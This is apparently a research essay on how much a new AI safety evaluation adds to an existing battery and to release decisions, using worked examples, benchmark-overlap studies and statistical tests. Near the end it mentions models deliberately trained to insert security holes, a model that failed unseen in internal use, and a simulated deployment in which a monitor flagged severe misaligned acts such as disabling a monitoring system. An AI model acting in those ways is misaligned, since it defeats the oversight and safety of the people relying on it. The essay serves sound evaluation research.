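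No statistic calculated from the same results can separate the 4 versions from the other 36, because an average, a confidence score or a recalibrated risk takes the same value for all 40. Recalibration might move the whole group across the decision threshold, but only together. To tell the versions apart, the developer needs new information, such as another measurement, data from inside the model, or a well-founded assumption about how such systems behave. In one of Mansouri and Arai's simulations, adding a known relationship between a measured and an unmeasured property raised the share of candidates they could settle from 16.1% to 97.0%, with no errors.

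A benchmark can estimate the properties it measures accurately and still give a poor estimate of the property that determines the action. In another simulation, Mansouri and Arai calculated intervals intended to contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals did so 94.98% of the time for the properties the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for the unmeasured property that determined the action.

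Completeness is a demanding standard because a single exception in a group violates it. With a 25% threshold, a developer that can't tell the 40 versions apart should release them all, since their risk is only 10%. The gap justifies another evaluation only if closing it would save more than the evaluation costs. Mansouri and Arai also give a version of their framework that accounts for costs. In that version, as in Howard's theory, the value of an extra measurement is the reduction in expected loss.

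Mansouri and Arai's largest tests used existing data on chemicals and materials. From Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds, they treated seven tests as the benchmark and an eighth, SR-p53, as the property that determined the right action. In JARVIS, a collection of data on materials, the benchmark was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, and the right action depended on whether the material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeded 1.0 electronvolt.

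Mansouri and Arai compared two policies on candidates they had set aside. The first made every decision from the benchmark, choosing the action that was right for most known candidates with similar evidence. The second used the benchmark only when all the similar known candidates required the same action and, for Tox21, numbered at least 50. For every other candidate, the second policy measured the deciding property.

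| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| False decisions using the benchmark alone | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Candidates settled without a new measurement | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| False decisions after measuring the rest | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Break-even cost of one measurement, as a share of the cost of a false decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The large fall in false decisions is much less impressive given that Mansouri and Arai settled the ambiguous cases by measuring the answer itself, which they did for more than 97% of the candidates in both data sets. These replays also concern compounds and materials, not AI releases, and an AI developer has no laboratory test that reveals whether a system would cause harm if released.

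The break-even costs are more useful because they show how much a perfect answer would be worth. In Tox21, the benchmark left almost every compound ambiguous by the strict standard (a mixed share of 97.9%), but decisions based on it were wrong only 1.19% of the time. Measuring the answer was therefore worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.18% as much as a false decision. In JARVIS, the benchmark led to far more mistakes, and a measurement was worthwhile at up to 20.7% of the cost of a false decision. For the AI system with a 10% risk, the limit is 10% of the cost of a wrongful release.

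Mansouri and Arai also compared ways of choosing the next measurement, using 187 materials from JARVIS and recording their choices before checking the outcomes. Choosing the measurement most likely to settle which action to take led to a decision in 72.0% of cases, with false decisions on 0.54% of all the materials tested. Choosing the most uncertain measurement, or the one most similar to the benchmark, led to a decision in only 15.1% of cases, with false decisions on 3.69% of all the materials, so about a quarter of those decisions were wrong.

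But this was an easy choice between only two measurements. One was a different calculation of the band gap, which had a 0.98 correlation with the answer, and the other was artificial, made by adding noise to the formation energy. The result supports choosing tests by the decision they could settle, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work when every available test is imperfect.

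Tox21 is a more realistic comparison, because the candidate measurements were other laboratory tests. Adding the best one let Mansouri and Arai decide 5.64% of the compounds, and adding a second raised this to 6.58%. A developer choosing among AI evaluations is probably closer to this situation, in which even a well-chosen test leaves most cases undecided.

### Writing down the action first

Before running an evaluation, a developer can write down which result would lead to which action. The statement should begin with the decision the developer would make without the evaluation. It should then list every possible result, including an inconclusive one, with a rough estimate of how often acceptable and unacceptable systems would produce it. From these estimates, the developer can calculate the new risk after each result and the action that follows, as in the table of graded results for C.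 If every result leads to the same action, the developer should drop the evaluation or find another reason to run it.

A written statement also makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result. Suppose a team expects to release a system, but it fails C. If nobody has defined how a narrow failure differs from a bad one, the team can easily persuade itself that the failure was narrow.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows one way to begin such a statement. For a decision at a company it calls RobotCorp, it lists the decision-maker, the purpose, the consequence of an error and whether the decision is reversible. The example originally concerned whether to deploy, but asking whether the company should keep investing in safety controls and evidence was more useful. An evaluation that couldn't change a release decision might still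 change an earlier decision of this kind.

Standard reports on AI evaluations may not record these commitments. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for reporting results and applies it to 635 benchmarks. Its framework covers preregistration and the protocol before a run, but its platform includes only items likely to appear in published documents and leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. An outsider would have to look there to find out what a developer had promised to do after a failure.

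The statement is useful only if the developer can follow it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that evaluates an AI agent already in use and repairs its faults. They prove that evaluation has no value, before counting its cost, if the firm has no capacity for repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. More generally, a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same whatever the firm finds. If a developer will keep a release date it promised customers regardless of the result, no pre-release evaluation has value for the decision to release.

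### Disputed risks and other uses

The starting risk is often the easiest number in the calculation to dispute. For the system with a 10% risk, the case for D doesn't depend on the exact figure, since a developer that put the risk at 6% or 20% would also hold the system after a failure. The exact figure matters more for the pass-or-fail version of C, which could change the decision of a developer that put the risk at 15%. But C would then be worth only 0.015 wrongful holds, so the disagreement hardly matters unless C is almost free to run.

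People may also be unable to agree on any probability. In the standard theory, free information can't have a negative value, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that its value can be negative when probabilities are not well specified, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. Even with agreed probabilities, a developer can lose by overreacting to a weak result, as it would if it held back the 10% system after a failure on C.

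An evaluation that couldn't affect a release may still help with other decisions. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making, but needn't determine whether a model launches. For example, a test of one debugging task can help developers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent. Other evaluations act as guardrails, and a rare but damaging failure on one of these may block a launch even if average quality has improved.

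Results also become less useful for later decisions as the system changes. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even between recorded updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they observed after an update, though they consider this figure imprecise. A developer that runs an evaluation mainly to inform a decision six months away may need to run it again by then.

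Public trust is another possible reason to run an evaluation. Regulators and customers may start from a different risk estimate than the developer. If a regulator with the same 25% threshold put the system's risk at 20%, a failure on C would raise that estimate to 33%, and the regulator would want the system held. Evaluation C would then be valuable to the regulator, though not to the developer.

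Almost any result might eventually be useful to someone, so a person who defends an evaluation because it could inform some other decision should name that decision, say who will make it, and check whether the result could change it. Each extra evaluation takes effort to run and, as *From More to Better* points out, also makes the results as a whole harder to interpret.

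## What can a new evaluation add to an existing battery?

Evaluation D was worth 0.09 wrongful holds for a system with a 10% risk, assuming D's results were independent of the baseline battery's within each group of systems. If the baseline already contains a similar test, a system that passed the old test will probably pass D too, so D is worth less. An added test's value also depends on how the developer combines results and which tests it has already adopted.

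### More than the developer already knows

Psychologists use the term incremental validity for what a test predicts beyond the information they already have. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by Sechrest about tests for clinics, schools and hiring. Sechrest argued that a test should improve not just on chance but on what psychologists can learn from a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and ideally from simpler and cheaper tests. A few years earlier, Meehl had recommended also asking whether the better prediction led to more effective treatment. A developer might similarly ask whether a new evaluation leads to better deployment decisions.

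By Sechrest's standard, a new cyberattack evaluation has to separate unacceptable systems from acceptable ones better than the developer could from the existing cyberattack tests, the results for the previous version and the amount of computing power used in training.

Benchmark builders often skip even the preliminary step of comparing their results with those of similar benchmarks. In the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 160 entries made this comparison and 294 did not. Psychologists were also slow to study incremental validity. Twenty-one years after Sechrest's paper, a review by Garb found only 32 studies that met its criteria. The review also found that adding videotapes of interviews to the transcripts didn't improve assessments.

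A new test can also appear to measure something new when it doesn't. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) gives the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The link between them disappears if a researcher adjusts for the recorded temperature, but ice cream sales still seem to predict deaths if the adjustment uses people's rough ratings of how hot it felt. This happened in 92% of 10,000 simulations with 120 observations each. More data makes the error more likely, because it makes the leftover link easier to detect without making the ratings less noisy. In one set of the paper's calculations, with moderately noisy measures and 30,000 people, the false positive rate was 76% instead of the intended 5%.

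Suppose a developer's existing cyberattack benchmark is noisy, and a second benchmark measures exactly the same skill. Adding the second will improve predictions, because combining two noisy measurements reduces the error. But this improvement doesn't show that the developer has found a separate danger. The developer might get the same improvement more cheaply by adding questions to the first benchmark.

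### How much do AI benchmarks overlap?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied the overlap in benchmark scores on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, with the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counted as two configurations. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work, such as handling requests from a bank's customers. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Among these, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79.

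Zhu then applied factor analysis, which treats each benchmark's scores as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus a part unique to that benchmark. The weights are called loadings, and the sum of a factor's squared loadings measures how much of the shared variation it explains. With three factors, the sums were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor explained 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%, of the shared variation.

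Zhu decided before the analysis to accept a factor only if it explained more variance than would be expected from random data of the same size. Only the first factor did, so the economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own by that rule. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, but Zhu treats this pattern as exploratory.

Some of the overlap arises because newer models tend to do better on everything, and the first factor followed release date closely. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty interval for the drop includes zero. Two tests that look interchangeable across two years of models may therefore give conflicting results more often for versions built in the same month, which are the ones a developer usually has to choose between.

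In a second analysis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. So the battery contains some information that a single average loses, even though the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

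This gain is less certain than the interval suggests. It appeared with two linear prediction methods but reversed with two decision-tree methods, where using three factors raised the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods fitted the data worse overall, which is a reason to trust them less, but Zhu hadn't chosen the method in advance. The gain also wasn't specific to economic benchmarks, since it averaged 0.048 for the other eight.

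Zhu's study tests predictions of benchmark scores and does not examine deployment decisions. If anything, a benchmark that the other eleven predict well is a weaker candidate for the battery, because the developer can guess most of its results without running it. The unexplained 19% could be noise, or it could be the part that matters for safety. Zhu points out that whether an economic benchmark adds information the others lack is a separate question, and that answering it would require hiding all four economic benchmarks at once or comparing the scores with something outside the battery.

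The same limitation affects Zhu's proposed procedure for builders of new benchmarks. They would check whether the benchmark separates from the general factor after adjusting for release date, and whether several factors predict its scores better than one average does. Zhu thinks a benchmark that fails both checks is measuring general progress again. But the first test of a danger could fail the prediction check because the battery contains nothing similar to predict it from. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs outside evidence instead.

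Two tests whose scores correlate at 0.79 can also lead to different decisions about many systems. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and each test's pass mark is its median, about a fifth of systems will pass one test and fail the other.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a similar pattern in 4,395 models tested on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and it correlated with model size, measured in parameters. Adjusting for size lowered the mean correlation between the puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that apparent general ability in such data is largely a proxy for size.

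Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The split was almost the same with the S-shaped curve but without size, so the single dominant factor had depended heavily on assuming a straight-line relationship. The new model predicted hidden puzzle scores with a lower average error than an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64).

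The number of abilities a battery seems to measure can change with the statistical model, so that number is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting an evaluation.

### Removing whole benchmarks

A more direct way to find out what a benchmark contributes is to remove it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this with nine benchmarks for AI agents, using 29,923 test runs that covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. They examined how reliably the benchmarks rank the underlying models. They defined reliability as the share of variation in the models' measured standing that reflects lasting differences between the models rather than the particular tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks used.

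Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding more tasks of the same kind helped much less. Even an unlimited number would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.10, because adding tasks doesn't test the models with different scaffolds. On a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

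Hardy and colleagues then removed each benchmark in turn and refitted their whole statistical model. Most removals made little difference. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which had the most runs, the widest range of scores and the clearest differences between models relative to noise, reduced reliability the most. They conclude that adding benchmarks does not necessarily add information.

Their results concern rankings of models, which matter less for a release decision because a developer usually releases a particular model with a particular scaffold. Individual benchmarks already ranked those combinations with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Whether a model crosses a decision threshold also depends on its actual score, and scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. A benchmark could be essential for ranking 54 models and still never lead a developer to withhold one. The developer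 can find out only by removing the benchmark and recomputing its decisions.

### Averages and vetoes

Suppose a system scores 0.90 on each of twelve evaluations, and the developer releases any system with an average of at least 0.80. The system then scores 0.20 on a thirteenth evaluation. Its average falls to 0.85, so the developer still releases the system. Even a score of zero would leave the average at 0.83, so the new evaluation can't affect the decision on this system, whatever it measures. The new evaluation would need more than a seventh of the total weight, instead of a thirteenth, for a score of 0.20 to bring the average below 0.80.

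If any single failure blocks release and the pass mark is 0.50, the developer holds the system back because of the 0.20 score, whatever the other twelve scores are.

Under this veto rule, the developer wrongly blocks more acceptable systems as the battery grows. If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails 5% of acceptable systems, only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. The developer therefore blocks about 40% of acceptable systems, and an eleventh such test raises that to about 43%.

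As a battery grows, a new test has to catch a much larger share of the remaining unacceptable versions to be worth adding, even if it is as accurate as the earlier tests. In the running example, one wrongful release counts as much as 3 wrongful holds. The first test wrongly holds 8 of the 160 acceptable versions, so it needs to catch at least 3 of the 40 unacceptable ones. The eleventh test adds about 5 wrongful holds, so it needs to catch at least 2 unacceptable versions that passed the other ten. If those ten already caught 36 of the 40, the eleventh has to catch half of the remaining 4.

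The figures of 40% and 43% assume that false alarms are independent. If every test instead wrongly failed the same acceptable systems, the combined false alarm rate would stay at 5% however many tests there were. Overlap therefore reduces both the additional problems a new test can catch and the false alarms it adds.

A developer could limit false alarms by making each test harder to fail. To keep the total at 5% with eleven independent tests, each could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of acceptable systems. But the tests would then also miss more of the unacceptable ones. Alternatively, the developer could leave the tests unchanged and block only systems that fail at least two. This rule would wrongly block 9% of acceptable systems with ten tests and 10% with eleven. But it would also release a system that failed only a test for help with biological attacks, and that failure alone might be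 reason enough to block it. Some developers may want a mixed rule, in which a few tests can block a release alone and the others count only in combination.

A poorly chosen rule can make an evaluation harmful. Evaluations C and D from the earlier example each fail 60% of unacceptable systems, but C also fails 30% of acceptable ones, while D fails only 10%. Suppose the developer has no other evidence about its 200 versions, so each starts with a 20% risk of being unacceptable, and the results of C and D are independent among acceptable systems and among unacceptable ones. The last column counts each wrongful release as 3 and each wrongful hold as 1.

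| Hold a version if it | Unacceptable versions held | Acceptable versions held | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails D | 24 | 16 | 64 |
| Fails C or D | 34 | 59 | 78 |
| Fails both C and D | 14 | 5 | 82 |

Adding C makes the decisions worse under either combined rule. If the developer instead calculated the risk from both results, it would get 18% for a version that passes D but fails C, which is below the 25% threshold, and 46% for one that fails D but passes C. It would then follow D in every case, so adding C would neither improve nor worsen its decisions.

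### Tests in sequence

Developers don't need to run every test on every system. *From More to Better* describes an "evidence ladder" in which technology companies can screen ideas with cheap simulations, test the promising ones on real users, and run longer studies to measure cumulative effects.

If a developer holds any version that fails C or D, it can stop testing a version after its first failure. The order of the evaluations then affects the amount of work but not the decisions. If the developer runs D first, 160 versions pass and go on to C, whereas if it runs C first, only 128 go on to D. Starting with C is therefore better when D is expensive, for example because it takes human experts weeks.

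A developer could also use C as a screen and run D only on the 72 versions that fail it. This saves 128 runs of D, but the developer then releases 16 unacceptable versions without testing them with D. These are the same decisions as in the last row of the table, which has the highest cost. A screening test should therefore miss very few unacceptable systems, even if it raises many false alarms for the next test to clear.

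Testing in sequence also leaves gaps in the records. When a system fails C and the developer stops testing, nobody learns whether D would have caught it too. Every system that both tests would have caught is recorded as caught by C alone, so D looks less useful than it is. For AI models that screen product ideas, *From More to Better* recommends testing a random sample of the ideas they reject. A developer could similarly run the rest of the battery on a random sample of the systems that fail an early test. With a screen like C, the developer should also run D on a sample of the systems that pass.

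### When people weigh the evidence

Anthropic had no formula for combining its virology results for Mythos 5.1. When people judge the evidence as a whole, a new evaluation can change a decision only by changing their minds, so a developer has to test how the evaluation affects their judgment.

Hunsley and Meyer treat this as a separate kind of incremental validity, in which researchers measure the accuracy of people's judgements with and without a test's results. They describe a 1981 experiment by Schwartz and Wiedel in which six trainee neurologists and psychiatrists diagnosed thirteen patients from case histories, physical examinations and medical tests such as brain scans. For half the cases, the trainees also saw the results of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. When they had seen these results, their diagnoses agreed significantly more often with those later recorded in the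 patients' charts. The experiment was very small, but its design is easy to copy.

An AI developer could compile evidence files on past systems and ask reviewers whether to release, restrict or hold each system. A randomly chosen half of the files would include the new evaluation's results. No reviewer should see the same system both ways, because people can't forget a result once they have read it. If the decisions are the same with and without the new results, the evaluation isn't affecting them, however informative it might be in a statistical model. The experiment could also reveal that reviewers hold a system because of one alarming transcript, even though the rest of the evidence shows the system is acceptable.

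### Which evaluation gets the credit?

If two tests flag the same systems, the one used second adds nothing. Hunsley and Meyer list the order in which researchers enter tests into an analysis as one of the main influences on findings about incremental validity.

Suppose the developer would release 16 unacceptable and 128 acceptable versions using its baseline battery alone. It adds three evaluations, J, K and L, and now holds any of those versions that fails at least one of them. Of the 16 unacceptable versions, 8 fail J, the same 8 fail K, and 4 others fail L. The developer also wrongly holds 6 acceptable versions that fail J, a different 6 that fail K, and 3 more that fail L.

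If the developer adopts J first, J prevents 8 wrongful releases, worth 24 wrongful holds, and causes 6 wrongful holds, for a net gain of 18. K then catches nothing new and causes 6 more wrongful holds, for a net loss of 6. If the developer adopts K first, K has the net gain of 18 and J has the net loss of 6. L has a net gain of 12 − 3 = 9 regardless of the order in which the developer adopts them.

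| Evaluation | Gain if adopted first | Gain if adopted last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 18 | −6 | 6 |
| K | 18 | −6 | 6 |
| L | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The gain from adding an evaluation last equals the loss from removing it from the full battery. Removing either J or K alone would improve the decisions by 6, but removing both would make them worse by 12 because no remaining evaluation would catch the 8 unacceptable versions. K is therefore worth 18 once J is removed, so the developer should remove one evaluation at a time and recompute the others' values after each removal.

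The last column averages an evaluation's gain over the six possible orders of adoption. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. J and K get the same value, and the three values add up to the total gain of 21. Twelve evaluations have about 479 million possible orders, but a developer can estimate the average from a random sample of them.

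The average is useful for dividing credit or funding between the teams that built the evaluations, but it's a poor guide to which evaluations to keep. K has a positive average of 6, yet a developer that already has J and L would make better decisions without K.

### Recomputing decisions and retiring tests

A developer can measure what an existing evaluation contributes by taking past systems with complete results, leaving out that evaluation's results, and reapplying the decision rule. Any decision that changes depended on the evaluation. The developer can then weigh the wrongful releases and wrongful holds that removing the evaluation would have caused or prevented, as it would for a proposed addition.

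After removing an evaluation, the developer also has to adjust the rest of the rule. If the rule calculates risk with a formula fitted to all the evaluations, the developer should refit the formula without that evaluation, as Hardy and colleagues did with their model. Otherwise the remaining evaluations keep weights that made sense only in combination with the missing one. If the rule uses an average, removing a test on which most systems do badly raises most systems' averages, so the old cut-off may become too lenient.

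An unchanged model ranking doesn't show that decisions would stay the same. Zhu cites a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left the model ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year.

Developers should apply the same standard to retiring an evaluation as to adding one. If removing it would leave every decision unchanged, it isn't worth running, and if removing it would improve the decisions, the developer has a stronger reason to drop it. Saturation is likely to produce many candidates for removal. A study that Zhu cites found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Under a veto rule, a test that no longer catches anything can still cause false alarms. Dropping an eleventh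 test of that kind would prevent wrongful holds on about 5 of the 160 acceptable versions.

*From More to Better* describes a disagreement among its specialist contributors about how to control the growing number of evaluations. Some wanted better infrastructure for running and inspecting large numbers of them, while others wanted to measure how closely each one relates to the organisation's main goals. Recomputing decisions is closer to the second approach, but it also needs the infrastructure, because the developer must have kept complete results for past systems.

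An evaluation can be more useful than its effect on past decisions suggests. If engineers know that a system must pass a test, they may fix the weaknesses it would reveal before anyone runs the test, so every system passes. Removing the test might remove their reason to fix those weaknesses. A test for a danger that only much more capable systems would pose will also have changed no decisions so far.

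A duplicate can also be worth keeping as a backup. If J's questions leak into training data and all 8 unacceptable versions that J used to catch start passing J, adding K improves the decisions by 18 instead of making them worse by 6. A developer could take K out of the decision rule but keep its questions secret, and occasionally run it on systems that pass J to check that they also pass K.

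## How can the criteria be used with few systems and unknown outcomes?

Recomputing past decisions is easy in the running example, where the developer has 200 versions and knows which are unacceptable. A real developer may have only a dozen past decisions, may get different results when it reruns the same tests, and may never learn what the systems it held back would have done.

### Twelve past decisions

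Suppose a developer has made 12 release decisions, and a proposed evaluation would have changed none of them. If the evaluation changes a share r of decisions in the long run, and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no change in 12 is (1 − r)¹². This chance is 5% when r is 22%, so the developer can rule out only rates above 22% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 unchanged decisions, and ruling out rates above 1% would take 299.

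The calculation should include only decisions that the evaluation could have changed. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether cutting coding tests off from the internet makes them reject good solutions. None of 281 previously accepted solutions failed, but for 222 the restricted and unrestricted set-ups were identical, so only 59 could have revealed a problem. Zero rejections out of 59 gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the rejection rate. Those 59 solutions came from only 25 tasks. If only the tasks are independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks affected is 11.29%.

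The same reasoning applies to a veto rule, under which a system that has failed one test can't be released by passing a new one. If 7 of the developer's 12 systems had already failed a test, the new evaluation could have changed only 5 decisions, and the upper limit would be 45%.

Related systems weaken the evidence further. Suppose the 12 systems are four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each of three models, and the evaluation always affects checkpoints of the same model alike. The developer then has only three independent observations, and the upper limit is 63%. Models from different companies can be related too. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats any two models in the same family tree as dependent, and confirms that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Llama 2-70B, from Meta. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) maps the links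 among 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family, including some that developers made by combining the parameters of several parent models.

A developer can account for known relationships between systems by treating each family as one observation, or by resampling whole families instead of single systems when bootstrapping. The versions in the running example all belong to one system, so even results from all 200 might not apply to the developer's next model.

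### Testing the changed decisions

When outcomes are known, a developer can test whether an added evaluation corrects more mistaken decisions than it introduces. The developer compares decisions about the same systems from the batteries with and without the addition, using McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. The test uses only the decisions that differ, because a system that gets the same decision from both batteries provides no evidence about which is more accurate. If the batteries are equally accurate, each changed decision is as likely to correct a mistake as to introduce one.

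Evaluation A changes 34 decisions, correcting 18 mistakes and making 16 new ones. A fair coin would split 34 tosses at least that unevenly 86% of the time, so there is no sign that A increases the number of correct decisions. However, this test counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the developer should also run it separately on the unacceptable and acceptable versions. For the unacceptable versions, this is the earlier coin-toss calculation, which gave 11%. For the acceptable versions, 14 of which moved up and 10 down, the test gives 54%.

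If the added evaluation changed very few decisions, the test can't give a clear answer. Five changes would all go the same way by luck 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. A developer with 12 past decisions could therefore reach the usual 5% significance level only if the evaluation changed at least six of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding agents, recommends choosing the smallest difference that would alter the decision and working out how many tasks and runs are needed to detect it. If the budget is too small, it advises narrowing the claim or giving no verdict.

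### Changes that a rerun would also cause

Chance can also change a decision when no evaluation has been added. Suppose a developer holds back any system that gives at least 10 harmful answers in 100 trials. A system with a true failure rate of 9% should pass, but the developer would hold it back about 40% of the time. If the developer ran the test twice, the two runs would lead to different decisions nearly half the time. Even with 1,000 trials and a limit of 100 harmful answers, the developer would hold the system back about 15% of the time.

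Such changes can be invisible in an overall score. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge which of two other models had answered each of 500 prompts better. Repeating the judging with identical settings moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Changes were more common when the judgment was close, occurring on 43% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties but only about 5% of those where it had a strong preference.

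Yorke then told the judge to put accuracy first, and 26.9% of the outcomes changed. Most of that was noise, since reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes under the old instructions and 19.3% under the new ones. Subtracting the average of those two figures leaves 6.7 percentage points due to the new instructions.

A developer can do the same with two batteries by running each twice. Suppose 34 decisions differ between the baseline and expanded batteries, 20 differ between the two baseline runs, and 24 differ between the two expanded runs. Reruns change 22 decisions on average, so the added evaluation accounts for about 12 of the 34 differences. This subtraction assumes that every run is fresh. If the developer instead adds the new results to its existing baseline results, both batteries share the baseline noise. The developer can then rerun only the new evaluation to see which changes recur.

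Plain reruns are likely to understate the noise. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen and Qian, 2026) found that, in tests where models call software functions, rewording the prompts without changing their meaning produced a standard deviation 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning them did. A developer that wants a realistic comparison should therefore rerun the baseline prompts and also reword some of them.

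Noise in individual results doesn't always change the decision. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the test environments and regraded 1,929 results from a project in which a coding agent repeatedly modified itself and its developers tracked the best version. Sixteen verdicts changed, but the same version still came first, because it had originally solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up only 87.

### Outcomes nobody sees

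A developer that holds a system never finds out how the system would have behaved after release, so it can't fill in the whole reclassification table. In the running example, the developer could observe the 22 versions that evaluation A moves up, because it released them under the baseline battery, but not the 12 that A moves down. It could therefore learn whether A's additional holds were justified, but not whether A's additional releases would have been safe.

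Faults in released systems can also go unnoticed, especially if the harm is rare. Suppose only half of the unacceptable versions cause harm that anyone notices. Of the 22 versions that A moves up, 8 are unacceptable, but only 4 would be recorded as unacceptable. The apparent share would be 18% instead of 36%. Because 18% is below the 25% threshold, a useful evaluation would seem to make the developer's decisions worse.

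A developer can create known outcomes by building models with deliberate faults, such as a model trained to put security holes in the code it writes. It can then check whether the expanded battery catches more of these models than the baseline does. This assumes that planted faults are about as hard to detect as accidental ones. Because the developer chooses how many faulty models to build, the experiment can estimate sensitivity but not how common unacceptable systems are, and net benefit depends on both. The labels also need checking, since 9 of the 112 solutions that Ding and colleagues used as controls passed in every run despite official records of failure.

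A panel of experts could instead judge past systems from all the available evidence except the new evaluation's results. If the panel saw those results, its judgments would partly depend on the evaluation they are meant to check. When unacceptable systems are uncommon, even a good panel will be wrong about many of the systems it labels "unacceptable". If it misjudged 10% of each group in the running example, it would give that label to 36 unacceptable versions and 16 acceptable ones, so nearly a third of the labels would be wrong.

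Later incidents are more direct evidence, but they are available only for systems that somebody has used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had learned. Such evaluations will catch the failures they were based on, so only different failures can show how much they add.

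### Estimating without a gold standard

Medical researchers face a similar problem with diseases that no test detects with certainty. In *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014) studied how much a newer test adds to the skin test for latent tuberculosis. They treated the disease as a hidden variable that influences both results. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, but only three of their frequencies are independent because all four add up to 100%. How common the disease is and the sensitivity and specificity of each test make five unknowns. The researchers therefore needed outside estimates of at least two of them.

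The running example shows what can go wrong without outside estimates. Suppose 28% of versions fail the baseline battery, 20% fail evaluation D and 8.8% fail both. If the two sets of results are independent within each group, both columns below fit these figures exactly.

| | Few unacceptable versions | Many unacceptable versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all versions that are unacceptable | 20% | 50% |
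| Unacceptable versions that fail the baseline | 60% | 48% |
| Acceptable versions that fail the baseline | 20% | 8% |
| Unacceptable versions that fail D | 60% | 36% |
| Acceptable versions that fail D | 10% | 4% |
| Risk of a version that passes both | 5% | 27% |

With a 25% threshold, the developer should release a version that passes both evaluations if the first column is true and hold it if the second is. More versions wouldn't show which is true, because the two explanations predict the same results. An outside estimate could, such as one from models with planted faults.

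Outside estimates still leave a lot of uncertainty. In one simulated example with 1,000 patients, Ling and colleagues estimated an IDI of 0.24 for the new test, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.51. If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, the method has two more unknowns and needs at least four outside estimates. For AI evaluations, the hidden variable may be the wrong one, because it represents whatever the tests have in common, which for a set of benchmarks could be general capability rather than harm.

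### Simulating a deployment

A developer can also estimate how a system would behave in use by simulating its deployment, even if it decides not to release the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, so neither model could damage live systems. An automated monitor then rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

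Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. A developer that tolerated a rate of 0.1% would release Astra and hold Sol, while one that tolerated 0.2% would release both.

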